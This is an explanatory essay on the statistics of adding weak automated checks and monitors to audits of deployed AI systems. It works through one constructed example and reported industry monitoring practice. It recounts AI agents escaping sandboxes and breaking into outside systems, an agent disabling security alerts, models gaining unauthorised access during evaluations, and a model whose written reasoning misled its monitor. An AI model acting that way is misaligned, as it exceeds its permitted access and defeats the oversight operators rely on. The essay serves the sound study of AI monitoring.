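# When an additional automated check adds information to an audit of a deployed AI system

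## What an audit sees and what an added check could contribute

An audit of a deployed AI system is an ongoing programme in which human reviewers read some of the system's real interactions and judge whether each one was sound. The interactions may be conversations with customers, or stretches of work that an AI agent did on its own with a user's files and tools. An interaction contains a failure if the system did something in it that the auditors want to catch, such as giving away a password or reporting a task as finished after abandoning it halfway. A check is an automated test that sorts the same interactions without a human reader. It can be a trained classifier, a second language model instructed to judge the first one's output, or a rule that searches for certain strings. Checks miss failures and raise false alarms. Even a poor check is attractive because it is inexpensive enough to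 run on every interaction, while people can read only a small part. But specialists who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether a poor check would teach the auditors anything.

The word "audit" also has a broader meaning. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) adopts a recent book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. That definition covers code reviews, analysis of donated user data and journalistic case studies, as well as reading interactions. He also distinguishes audits before deployment, which test the uses a developer expects, from audits after deployment, which examine what the system did. Reading a sample of real traffic is an audit after deployment.

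### Who audits deployed systems in late 2026

On the public record, the companies that build AI systems do most of the review of their real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes monitors that track the work of AI agents inside the company. They are meant for cases like one in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace messaging tool, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and compares how different models continue them from the same point. It concedes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

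A developer can have its audits done by people who don't build the product. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a department that reports directly to the board, like those at banks and listed companies. The department would examine the model's behaviour, the technical systems around the model (logging, monitoring, incident response) and the company's governance. Under this scheme, a proposed check belongs with the technical systems, since the auditors need to know whether it works on live traffic and not just in a test. When a product team reviews its own product, Diakopoulos would call the exercise an evaluation or assurance rather than an audit.

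Outside assessors took on a larger role in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the heads of six AI companies signed a White House document in September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access close to an employee's. METR had much less access before then. Its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on the company's internal report alone. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

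Very little of this outside work involves reading customers' interactions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have hardware, desks and system access at Anthropic, but no access to customer data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI on training, evaluations and internal deployment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo's material includes "flagged behaviors", which are cases that a person or system at OpenAI has already picked out. Such cases can be very instructive, but they can't show how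 often the system fails without being flagged. Measuring that requires someone to read randomly selected interactions, and for now the people who do so are usually paid by the developer.

### Why people read only a small share

The most obvious reason to read only a sample is volume. If a system has 10 million interactions a month and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all would take about 333,000 hours, the full-time work of some 2,300 reviewers. A sample of 20,000 would take about 670 hours, or between four and five reviewers. Both figures would be higher for long agent sessions, which can run to hundreds of steps. Privacy further limits how much auditors can read, since a company that bars outsiders from customer data also has reason to limit what its own staff read.

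Investigators run into the same limit even when they have a single incident to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). In effect, the investigators added an unreliable check because they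 would otherwise have left most of the record unread.

Public debate about audits has focused much more on how deeply auditors may look into a model than on how much they can examine. Goyal and colleagues compared the two. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, but access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's answers. The first result comes from 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so its exact size won't carry over to a chatbot, but the reason for it should. A rate is an average over many cases, so an auditor who sees only a few will estimate it poorly, however well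 he understands each one.

### A constructed example

The rest of the argument uses one invented example. A system handles 10 million interactions a month, and 1 in 20,000 contains the failure that the auditors are looking for. This share is the *failure rate*, which statisticians call prevalence, and it amounts to 500 failures a month. The auditors don't know these figures, but the example specifies them so that readers can compare what the auditors learn with the truth.

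Reviewers read a *random sample* of 20,000 of the interactions, which means that chance picks each one, with a known probability, regardless of any check's result. *Coverage*, the share of all interactions that they read, is 0.2%. On average the sample contains one failure, and the reviewers may overlook it. Suppose that their *sensitivity*, the share of failures they recognise among those they read, is 80%, and that they never mistake a sound interaction for a failure. The auditors can then expect 0.8 *confirmed finds* a month, where a confirmed find is a real failure that a reviewer has read and recognised. Because failures are rare, the chance that the auditors find none of a month's 500 failures is e^(−0.8), or 45%.

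Now somebody proposes a check that would run on all 10 million interactions. Its sensitivity, here the share of real failures that it flags, is 40%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound interactions that it flags, is 0.5%. (Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 99.5%.) Every interaction then falls into one of four cells:

| | Real failure | Sound interaction | Total |
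|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | about 50,000 | about 50,200 |
| Not flagged | 300 | about 9,949,500 | about 9,949,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,999,500 | 10,000,000 |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are calculated down the columns. *Precision*, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is calculated across the top row. It is the share of flagged interactions that are real failures, here 200 out of 50,200, or 0.4%. More than 99% of the flags are wrong because sound interactions outnumber failures by almost 20,000 to one. It is easy to confuse these quantities and take a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to mean that nearly every flag is right.

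The *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of a failure. It equals sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.40/0.005 = 80. Before the check, the odds that a given interaction contains a failure are 1 to 19,999. A flag raises them to 80 to 19,999, or about 1 to 250. The flag is strong evidence by this measure, but the flagged interaction is still almost certainly sound because failures are so rare to begin with.

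The table omits one important quantity, *overlap*, which is the degree to which the check and the reviewers catch and miss the same failures. Unless stated otherwise, the example assumes that the two err independently, so reviewers recognise 80% of the failures they read whether or not the check has flagged them. If they read every flagged interaction, they would confirm 160 of the 200 real failures there. Even if they could read all the traffic, both they and the check would miss 60 of the 500 failures. Independence is a convenient assumption but often a doubtful one. If reviewers and the check both find blatant failures easy to catch and subtle ones hard, reviewers would confirm more than 160 of the flagged failures, but both would miss more than 60 failures even if reviewers read all the traffic.

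### What a clean month rules out

When a month's reading produces no confirmed finds, it is tempting to report that the failure is absent or negligible. Statisticians have a quick way to see how much such a result permits, the rule of three. Suppose first that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n random readings contain no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or 2.996. Rounding that to 3 gives

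p ≈ 3/n.

With 20,000 readings the bound is 3/20,000, or 1 failure in about 6,700 interactions.

But the reviewers in the example miss a fifth of the failures they read. Each reading produces a confirmed find with probability 0.8p, so the 20,000 readings are equivalent to 16,000 perfect ones. The bound becomes 3/16,000, or about 1 in 5,300. A system at that rate would fail about 1,900 times a month, nearly four times as often as the system in the example. The correction also depends on knowing that reviewers recognise 80% of failures. If they recognised only 40%, the bound after a clean month would be about 1 in 2,700, and the auditors could not detect the lower recognition rate from the clean month alone.

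More reading lowers the bound, but slowly. Reviewers would have to read 75,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of at least one confirmed find at the true rate, which would take nearly four months at their present pace. They could pool results across those months if the system stayed the same. But Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, enough time for these reviewers to read about 72,000 interactions, so they might well be reading a different model's output before they reached 75,000. Users and their tasks also change, a difficulty OpenAI mentions in discussing its own monitoring.

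### Three meanings of "adds information"

The audit finds nothing in 45% of months, and those results rule out very little, so an added check seems to have plenty of room to help. Whether the proposed check would help depends on what it is meant to do.

One reason to add a check is to find more failures. A developer who wants to fix a fault needs examples of it, and the random sample supplies fewer than one a month. The check flags 200, but it also raises 50,000 false flags, so a reviewer must read the flagged cases to confirm which are failures.

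An auditor may instead want a better estimate of the failure rate, and a check that helps find failures can be nearly useless for this. Suppose the number of failures doubled from 500 to 1,000. The check would raise about 200 more flags than the usual 50,200. But even if its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the number of false flags would vary by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation of about 220. An auditor who watched only the total number of flags could easily miss the doubling. To estimate the failure rate with the check, the auditor would have to combine its flags with human reading in some planned way.

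An audit may also inform a decision, such as whether to withdraw a feature, delay a release or pay for a repair. Information is then whatever could change that decision. Suppose a developer will withdraw a feature only if it fails more than 1,000 times a month. Reviewers read every flag and confirm 160 failures, which the developer scales up to 500 to allow for what the check and the reviewers miss. The reviewers have learned a good deal, but the feature stays. If one confirmed leak of a patient's medical record were enough to shut the feature down, the first finding would decide the question and the other 159 would not affect the decision. A finding also doesn't lead to action by itself, since audits give other people something to act on, as Diakopoulos stresses. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen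 of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Much of the disagreement about weak checks starts with what people want a check to contribute. People from medical screening or computer security mostly want to find failures, and argue over how many a check turns up and how much trouble the false alarms cause. Reliability engineers also want to find failures, but count only those the existing safeguard would have let through. Survey statisticians want to estimate the failure rate, and have little use for examples that weren't drawn at random. Decision theorists would first ask what the auditors plan to do if the check finds something and if it doesn't.

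## The case for adding a weak check where the audit reads little

People who want an audit to find more failures usually favour adding the check, because most failures are in interactions that nobody reads. In the constructed example, on average, reviewers never see 499 of the month's 500 failures. Training them better would hardly help, because even if they recognised every failure they read, they would find an average of one a month instead of 0.8. A check that runs on all the traffic can direct them to interactions where failures are more common, even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

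### Reading flags instead of a random sample

If the reviewers draw their 20,000 readings at random from the 50,200 interactions that the check flagged, 200 of which are real failures, they will read about 80 of those failures (20,000 × 200/50,200). They will confirm about 64, compared with 0.8 if they draw the same number of readings at random from all interactions.

At a precision of 0.4%, an interaction flagged by the check is 80 times as likely to contain a failure as one chosen at random, since only one interaction in 20,000 contains a failure. This factor is almost exactly the check's likelihood ratio.

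The reviewers can read flagged interactions and still keep a random sample. If they read 5,000 flagged interactions and 15,000 random ones, they would confirm about 16 failures among the flagged interactions and 0.6 in the random sample. The smaller random sample would support a weaker conclusion if they found no failures in it, with the upper bound on the failure rate rising from about 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 4,000.

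### The break-even rule

The comparison can be put generally. Let p be the failure rate, s the check's sensitivity, q the share of all interactions that it flags, and r the reviewers' own sensitivity. A share sp of all interactions are failures that the check flags, so its precision is sp/q. With n readings, the expected numbers of confirmed finds are

reading flags: n × r × sp/q

reading at random: n × r × p

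The first divided by the second is s/q, so reading flags finds more failures whenever the check's sensitivity (s) exceeds the share of all interactions that it flags (q). In the example, s is 40% and q is 0.502%.

This rule does not depend on the failure rate. When failures are rarer, a check's precision is lower, but random reading also finds proportionally fewer failures. If only one interaction in a million contained a failure, the example's check would have a precision of 0.008%, but a flagged interaction would still be 80 times as likely to contain a failure as a randomly chosen one.

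The rule is also very easy to satisfy. A check that flagged 1% of interactions at random would catch 1% of the failures, and reading its flags would be the same as reading a random sample. Any check that does better than random flagging passes. One with a sensitivity of 5% and the example's false-alarm rate would flag only 25 of the 500 failures, but reading 20,000 of its flags would still give the reviewers 8 confirmed finds. A check fails only if it flags sound interactions at a higher rate than failures. A language model used as a judge might do that if it marked down cautious answers and let confident false ones through.

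The derivation assumes that reviewers recognise failures as readily among flagged interactions as in a random sample. They may not, if thousands of false alarms have led them to expect no failures. But their sensitivity on flagged interactions could fall from 80% to about 1% before random reading did equally well. Smaller losses do happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some training environments that human reviewers then dismissed as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

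### How coverage changes the gain

The gain depends on how much of the traffic reviewers already read. If they read half, they open 250 of the 500 failures and confirm 200. The check flags 100 of the 250 failures in the unread half. If reviewers then read everything the check flags in that half, they confirm 80 more. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Confirmed finds from random reading | Most that flags in the unread part can add |
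|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 160 |
| 10% | 40 | 144 |
| 50% | 200 | 80 |
| 90% | 360 | 16 |

One in every 314 flags leads to a confirmed find at any level of coverage, but higher coverage leaves fewer failures to discover. At 0.2% coverage the flags multiply the finds 200-fold, at 50% they add 40%, and at 90% they add about 4%. A clinic that tries out an assistant on a few hundred conversations a week, and has staff read most of them, could reasonably decide not to build a check. Proponents have in mind systems with 10 million interactions a month, where nobody can read most of them.

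### Adding a second stage

Designers of two-stage screening would not hand 50,200 raw flags to people. They run an inexpensive check on everything and a more costly one on whatever the first has flagged. Suppose the second check is a capable language model that catches 90% of the failures it examines and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound interactions. It would pass on 180 of the 200 real failures and 2,500 of the 50,000 false flags. Precision rises from 0.4% to 6.7%, and reviewers who read all 2,680 remaining cases confirm 144 failures. They find more than twice as many as they did among 20,000 raw flags, with about an eighth of the reading. The costly model has to examine only 0.5% of the traffic. (The calculation assumes that the second check does as well on flagged interactions as on others. False flags that fooled the first check might well fool the second.)

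Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted this design independently, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of one month's research papers. In both systems, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) screens the traffic first, and a language model examines what the probe flags. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the network and classify a request together with its answer, while DeepMind's use one middle layer and classify the request alone. DeepMind found that existing jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it used.

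Both of those systems detect misuse by users, but automated review is now also applied to what AI agents do on their own. Diario TI (2026) reports that a DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact. Most of the events it flagged came from the agent's misunderstanding or excessive zeal, not adversarial intent. An auditor looking only for sabotage would count those events as false alarms, but many would be valid finds for an auditor who wanted to know when agents exceed their instructions. A check's precision therefore depends on which failures the auditors have agreed to look for.

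### Incidents in the part that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%

Events at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 come close to the constructed example. The company runs automated monitors over its internal traffic, but some of them cover only a sample. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary on the report, the monitors cover all extended-thinking output from common agent software, 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the remainder. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. The incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

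On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they came to light only in a retrospective review, which an OpenAI disclosure had prompted. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, so the incidents amounted to one run in 47,000, less than half the failure rate in the example. A monitor that examined a random 0.2% of those runs, or about 280, would have had a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

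A monitor is more likely to see part of a given run if it samples individual calls to the model instead of whole runs. In a run of 300 calls, the chance that at least one lands in a 0.2% sample is 45%. But that call may well be harmless, and a monitor that sees only that call might have nothing to flag.

Proponents can fairly say that these incidents support their case in two ways. Human reviewers read far too little to find them, and the automated monitoring also covered little, even though the main advantage of an automated check is that it doesn't need to sample. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. It writes that it generally ran automated reviews of evaluations only after the fact and on a sample of transcripts, and that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It also ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. They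 found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but they did find several faulty configurations that models had used.

### The scan of contractor conversations

The August report also describes a scan of eleven months of unmonitored traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging of flags, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. At two minutes per exchange, it would have taken people about 4.4 million hours to read them all.

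Anthropic instead had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message that a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers on purpose. That left 62. Staff read all 62, together with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they did identify a handful of conversations with potential for both harmless and harmful use. (One can't divide 1,197 by 133 million to get the share flagged, because a transcript can contain many exchanges.)

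The scan confirmed no cases of misuse, which is the measure this view uses. It was still a much better use of the staff's time than reading 92 random transcripts, which would almost certainly have contained no misuse even if there had been dozens of cases. The result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 would recognise a careful attempt to get help with a weapon. The flagged red-teaming transcripts show that the scan responds to deliberate provocation, but not how much of it the scan missed. Anthropic itself was only partly reassured. The Next Web quotes its conclusion that discovering the gap makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

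### A very weak check based on users' moods

OpenAI has tried a far weaker signal, a worsening in the user's mood. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models look for past ChatGPT conversations in which this happened, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

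If the auditors used such a signal alone to choose what to read, the effect in the example would be very small, raising the expected finds from 20,000 readings from 0.8 to at most 1.6. If "twice as likely" means twice as likely as in the other conversations, the gain over random reading is slightly smaller, about 1.8-fold if a tenth of all conversations deteriorate. The signal passes the break-even rule, but auditors using it would still find nothing in at least one month in five.

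Sheahan's examples suggest a better reason to use it. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the wording could have meant either cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted rows, and the user came back to report that all the data had gone. A reviewer who read only the request and the code could easily have missed the failure, but the user's complaint makes it recognisable. Selecting conversations in which sentiment worsens may therefore make reviewers more likely to recognise a failure when they read one, as well as raise the share of failures among the conversations they open. It doesn't help with failures that users never notice, which may include an assistant sending a user's password to a third party.

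The doubling depends on AI judges' verdicts. Sheahan compared such judges with human experts on a separate test set and found that newer models agreed with the experts more closely. But that set contained more problem behaviour than real traffic does, and a judge's precision will be lower where failures are rarer.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, which began during internal cybersecurity evaluations that the company was not monitoring for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the first layer consists of probes on the model's internal activity, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. A language model then reviews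 the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigative agent reconstructs suspicious cases, and for sensitive work a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before a person is alerted.

OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, in case they missed something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) adds that frontier reinforcement-learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the probes and go to the language model. So for the workloads it worries about most, OpenAI has decided not to use the weakest check to filter what the stronger one reviews.

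The company gives two alert times as evidence that the system works. It replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with the new monitors, and Business Today reports that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In September, during a real training run, a model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

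Both figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. OpenAI expanded the system because of the Hugging Face incident, so the replay tests the monitors on a failure their designers had already studied. The September case is better evidence because it was live, but it is a single success. Diario TI found no detection rates in the post. False alarms also limit how OpenAI uses the alerts. Only alerts from frontier training can wake somebody at night, and the company has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic.

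A check that is supposed to run on everything may not do so. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In the constructed example, a gap of that size would reduce the check's effective sensitivity from 40% to 36% if failures were spread evenly, and by more if they were concentrated in the gap. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found, and it has continued to widen coverage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

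### Failures that the count of finds leaves out

The proponents are right that a weak check can multiply the number of failures a thinly spread audit finds. But they judge the check by that number, which doesn't show how many failures remain. In the example, reviewers who read 20,000 flags confirm 64 failures and leave 436 undiscovered. Reading more flags would never reveal 300 of those, because they carry no flag.

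The number of failures found doesn't even indicate how many remain unfound. A check with 40% sensitivity flags 200 real failures when there are 500 in all, and a check with 10% sensitivity also flags 200 when there are 2,000. Reviewers who read every flag would confirm 160 failures in both cases and couldn't tell from them which case they were in. If the number found later declined, the developer might have repaired the system, or the failures might have changed into a kind that the check doesn't detect.

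Sensitivity can vary that much. Diario TI reports that, in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions without access to its written reasoning and about 1% with access. Apparently the model's justifications misled the monitor. A check with a sensitivity of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still pass the break-even rule. Reading a flagged case would be twice as productive as reading a random one, but the check would miss 99 failures in 100.

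In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks Anthropic whether it can now affirm that the three incidents among its 141,006 runs were the only ones. Finding three incidents doesn't show that there were no others. OpenAI made the same distinction in March 2026 about an earlier version of its monitoring. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said the system had surfaced cases that "likely would have gone unnoticed", but admitted that it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the system missed in real traffic.

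## The case against adding it: false alarms when failures are rare

Sceptics can object to the check even if they accept that a flagged interaction in the example is 80 times as likely as a random one to contain a failure. The check would produce about 50,000 false flags a month along with the 200 real ones, and somebody would have to sort them. This argument comes from computer security, where people have been running automated checks over very large logs since about 1980.

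### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system searches a computer installation's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site that each day writes a million log records and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the failure rate is 1 in 50,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

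Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 1,000. The officer then gets about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, so about 2% of the alarms are real. For about two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. The base-rate fallacy in the paper's title means judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring the rarity of what it tests for.

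Axelsson wanted at least half of all alarms to be real because he thought an officer who kept finding nothing would stop looking. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. A trial reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) now provides some evidence from AI. People asked to approve a coding agent's commands blocked about 17% of dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

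Auditors, however, are under less time pressure than a security officer, who has to react while an intrusion may still be under way. They can read last month's flags in any order and leave some unread, so they could accept a precision well below one half if they had enough time to do the reading.

### Why the false-alarm rate decides precision

The previous section wrote precision as sp/q, with p the failure rate, s the check's sensitivity and q the share flagged. If f is the false-alarm rate, then q is made up of real flags, sp, and false ones, f(1 − p). So

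precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Half of all flags are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which for small p means that the false-alarm rate f is about sp. In the example, sp is 0.4/20,000, or 1 in 50,000. The check's false-alarm rate is 1 in 200, or 250 times that.

Better sensitivity would barely improve precision. If the check caught all 500 failures and raised as many false alarms as before, precision would rise from 0.4% to 1%. Catching every failure would multiply the real flags by only 2.5, and false flags currently outnumber real ones by 250 to one. Axelsson advised comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of harmless events.

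Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a deployed check that decides whether Claude Code, its coding agent, may carry out an action without asking the user. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the sound ones. It also missed 17% of a separate set of 52 actions in which the agent really had overstepped. A check with those rates would flag 415 of the example's 500 failures, along with 40,000 sound interactions, for a precision of about 1%. Anthropic can tolerate wrong blocks because the agent usually finds another way to proceed, but in an audit each false flag takes up a person's time.

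Lower rates are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic when run without blocking anything. The company's previous system had refused 0.38%. These figures include correct flags as well as false ones, so they are only upper limits on the false-alarm rates. A check that flagged 0.05% of the example's traffic would produce 5,000 flags, and even if these included all 500 failures, precision would be only 10%. That fails Axelsson's standard, but an audit could probably still review all 5,000 flags.

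A low flag rate can also mean that a check catches very little. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for sorting network traffic, reports results from a day when attacks made up 0.5% of the traffic, 100 times the failure rate in the example. The system's first stage flagged only 0.11% of the traffic, and 5.9% of those flags were right, which implies that it caught about 1.3% of the attacks.

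Small tests can't establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested language models as monitors on 50 cases in which an agent's work called for disclosure and 50 in which it didn't. The monitors raised false alarms on 12% to 88% of the cases that didn't call for disclosure, depending on the model and the set-up. Rates on ordinary traffic may well be lower, but even a monitor with no false alarms in 50 cases could have a true rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 sound interactions without a false alarm.

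### The reading load

The earlier estimate of two minutes per interaction covered only reading. If recording a judgement takes another minute, the current audit's 20,000 readings take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about seven reviewers. Reviewing the 50,000 false flags would take another 2,500 hours and require about 17 more reviewers. Reviewing the 200 real failures among the flags would take ten hours.

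A team that adopts a check for leaked passwords will soon hear proposals for others, such as checks for invented citations, abandoned tasks or deleted files. Suppose it adopts ten, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and their false alarms are independent. The probability that none of the ten flags a sound interaction is 0.995^10, or 95.1%. About 4.9% of sound interactions, some 489,000 a month, would therefore get at least one flag, and reading them would take about 24,000 hours. If the ten checks always raised false alarms on the same interactions, the share would stay at 0.5%. Most real sets of checks will fall somewhere between.

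False alarms also accumulate within a long agent session when a check judges each step separately. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per step, 78% of entirely sound 300-step sessions would be flagged at least once if the errors were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured how far flags depart from independence, using a probe meant to catch an agent at the moment it leaks something. With the probe set to flag 5% of calls, independent flags would have marked about 69% of test episodes. The probe marked 59%, only somewhat fewer, because its flags clustered in the same episodes.

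False alarms accumulate over a session, which makes counts of alerts hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, have included a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". That may be right, but at the 0.4% false-alarm rate measured earlier, a session of 26 sound tool calls would have a 10% chance of a block if the errors were independent. Judging the claim requires knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

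Proponents can rightly reply that reviewers don't have to read every flag, so the check need not take 2,500 hours. Reviewers could draw 2,000 flags at random, spend 100 hours on them and expect about six confirmed finds. But about 192 of the 200 failures the check flagged would then go unread. Reviewers could instead put the flags in order. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks a safety monitor's alarms for human review without cancelling any of them. A good ranking would miss fewer failures than a random draw, but it is another check, with errors of its own.

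### Raising the threshold

Most checks produce a score, and the auditors choose how high it must be to count as a flag. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but also lowers sensitivity, as Axelsson noted of the detectors he reviewed. How much sensitivity is lost depends on how the scores are distributed. A standard textbook model assumes that the scores of sound interactions and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Fitting the curves to the example's check (40% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%) gives these monthly results:

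| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 40% | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 17% | 83 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 3.7% | 19 | 200 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The earlier figure of 1 in 50,000 assumed that sensitivity would stay at 40%. Under this model sensitivity falls as the threshold gets stricter, and when it is strict enough that half of the flags are real, the check finds one failure a month. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and a rule that searches for the exact text of a stored password might catch some leaks with almost no false alarms. But for a check that relies on vaguer signs, adjusting the threshold won't be enough to reach the precision Axelsson wanted.

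The second row offers a more attractive trade-off. It cuts the reading from 2,500 hours to about 250 and keeps 83 of the 200 real flags. Some developers already tend to favour this kind of trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of Google DeepMind's misuse probes by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless traffic.

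### Running a second check on the flags

The strongest reply to the sceptics is the second stage described earlier. A stricter version, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, would keep 160 of the 200 real flags and 1,000 of the 50,000 false ones. Precision would rise to 14%, and reviewers could read all the remaining flags in 58 hours.

The gain is so large because the likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply. The first check's ratio is 80 and the second's is 40 (0.80/0.02), so when both flag an interaction, the odds that it contains a failure are 3,200 times the original odds. A third check as good as the second would leave 128 real flags and 20 false ones. But each added check also misses a fifth of the real failures that reach it, so the three together would catch only about 26% of all failures.

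Again, the calculation is correct only if the second check performs as well on flagged interactions as on others. But a correct answer about resetting a password might well set off both checks because it repeatedly mentions credentials. If the second check raised false alarms on 20% of the first one's false flags, 10,000 false flags would remain, precision would be 1.6%, and reading the flagged interactions would take about 500 hours.

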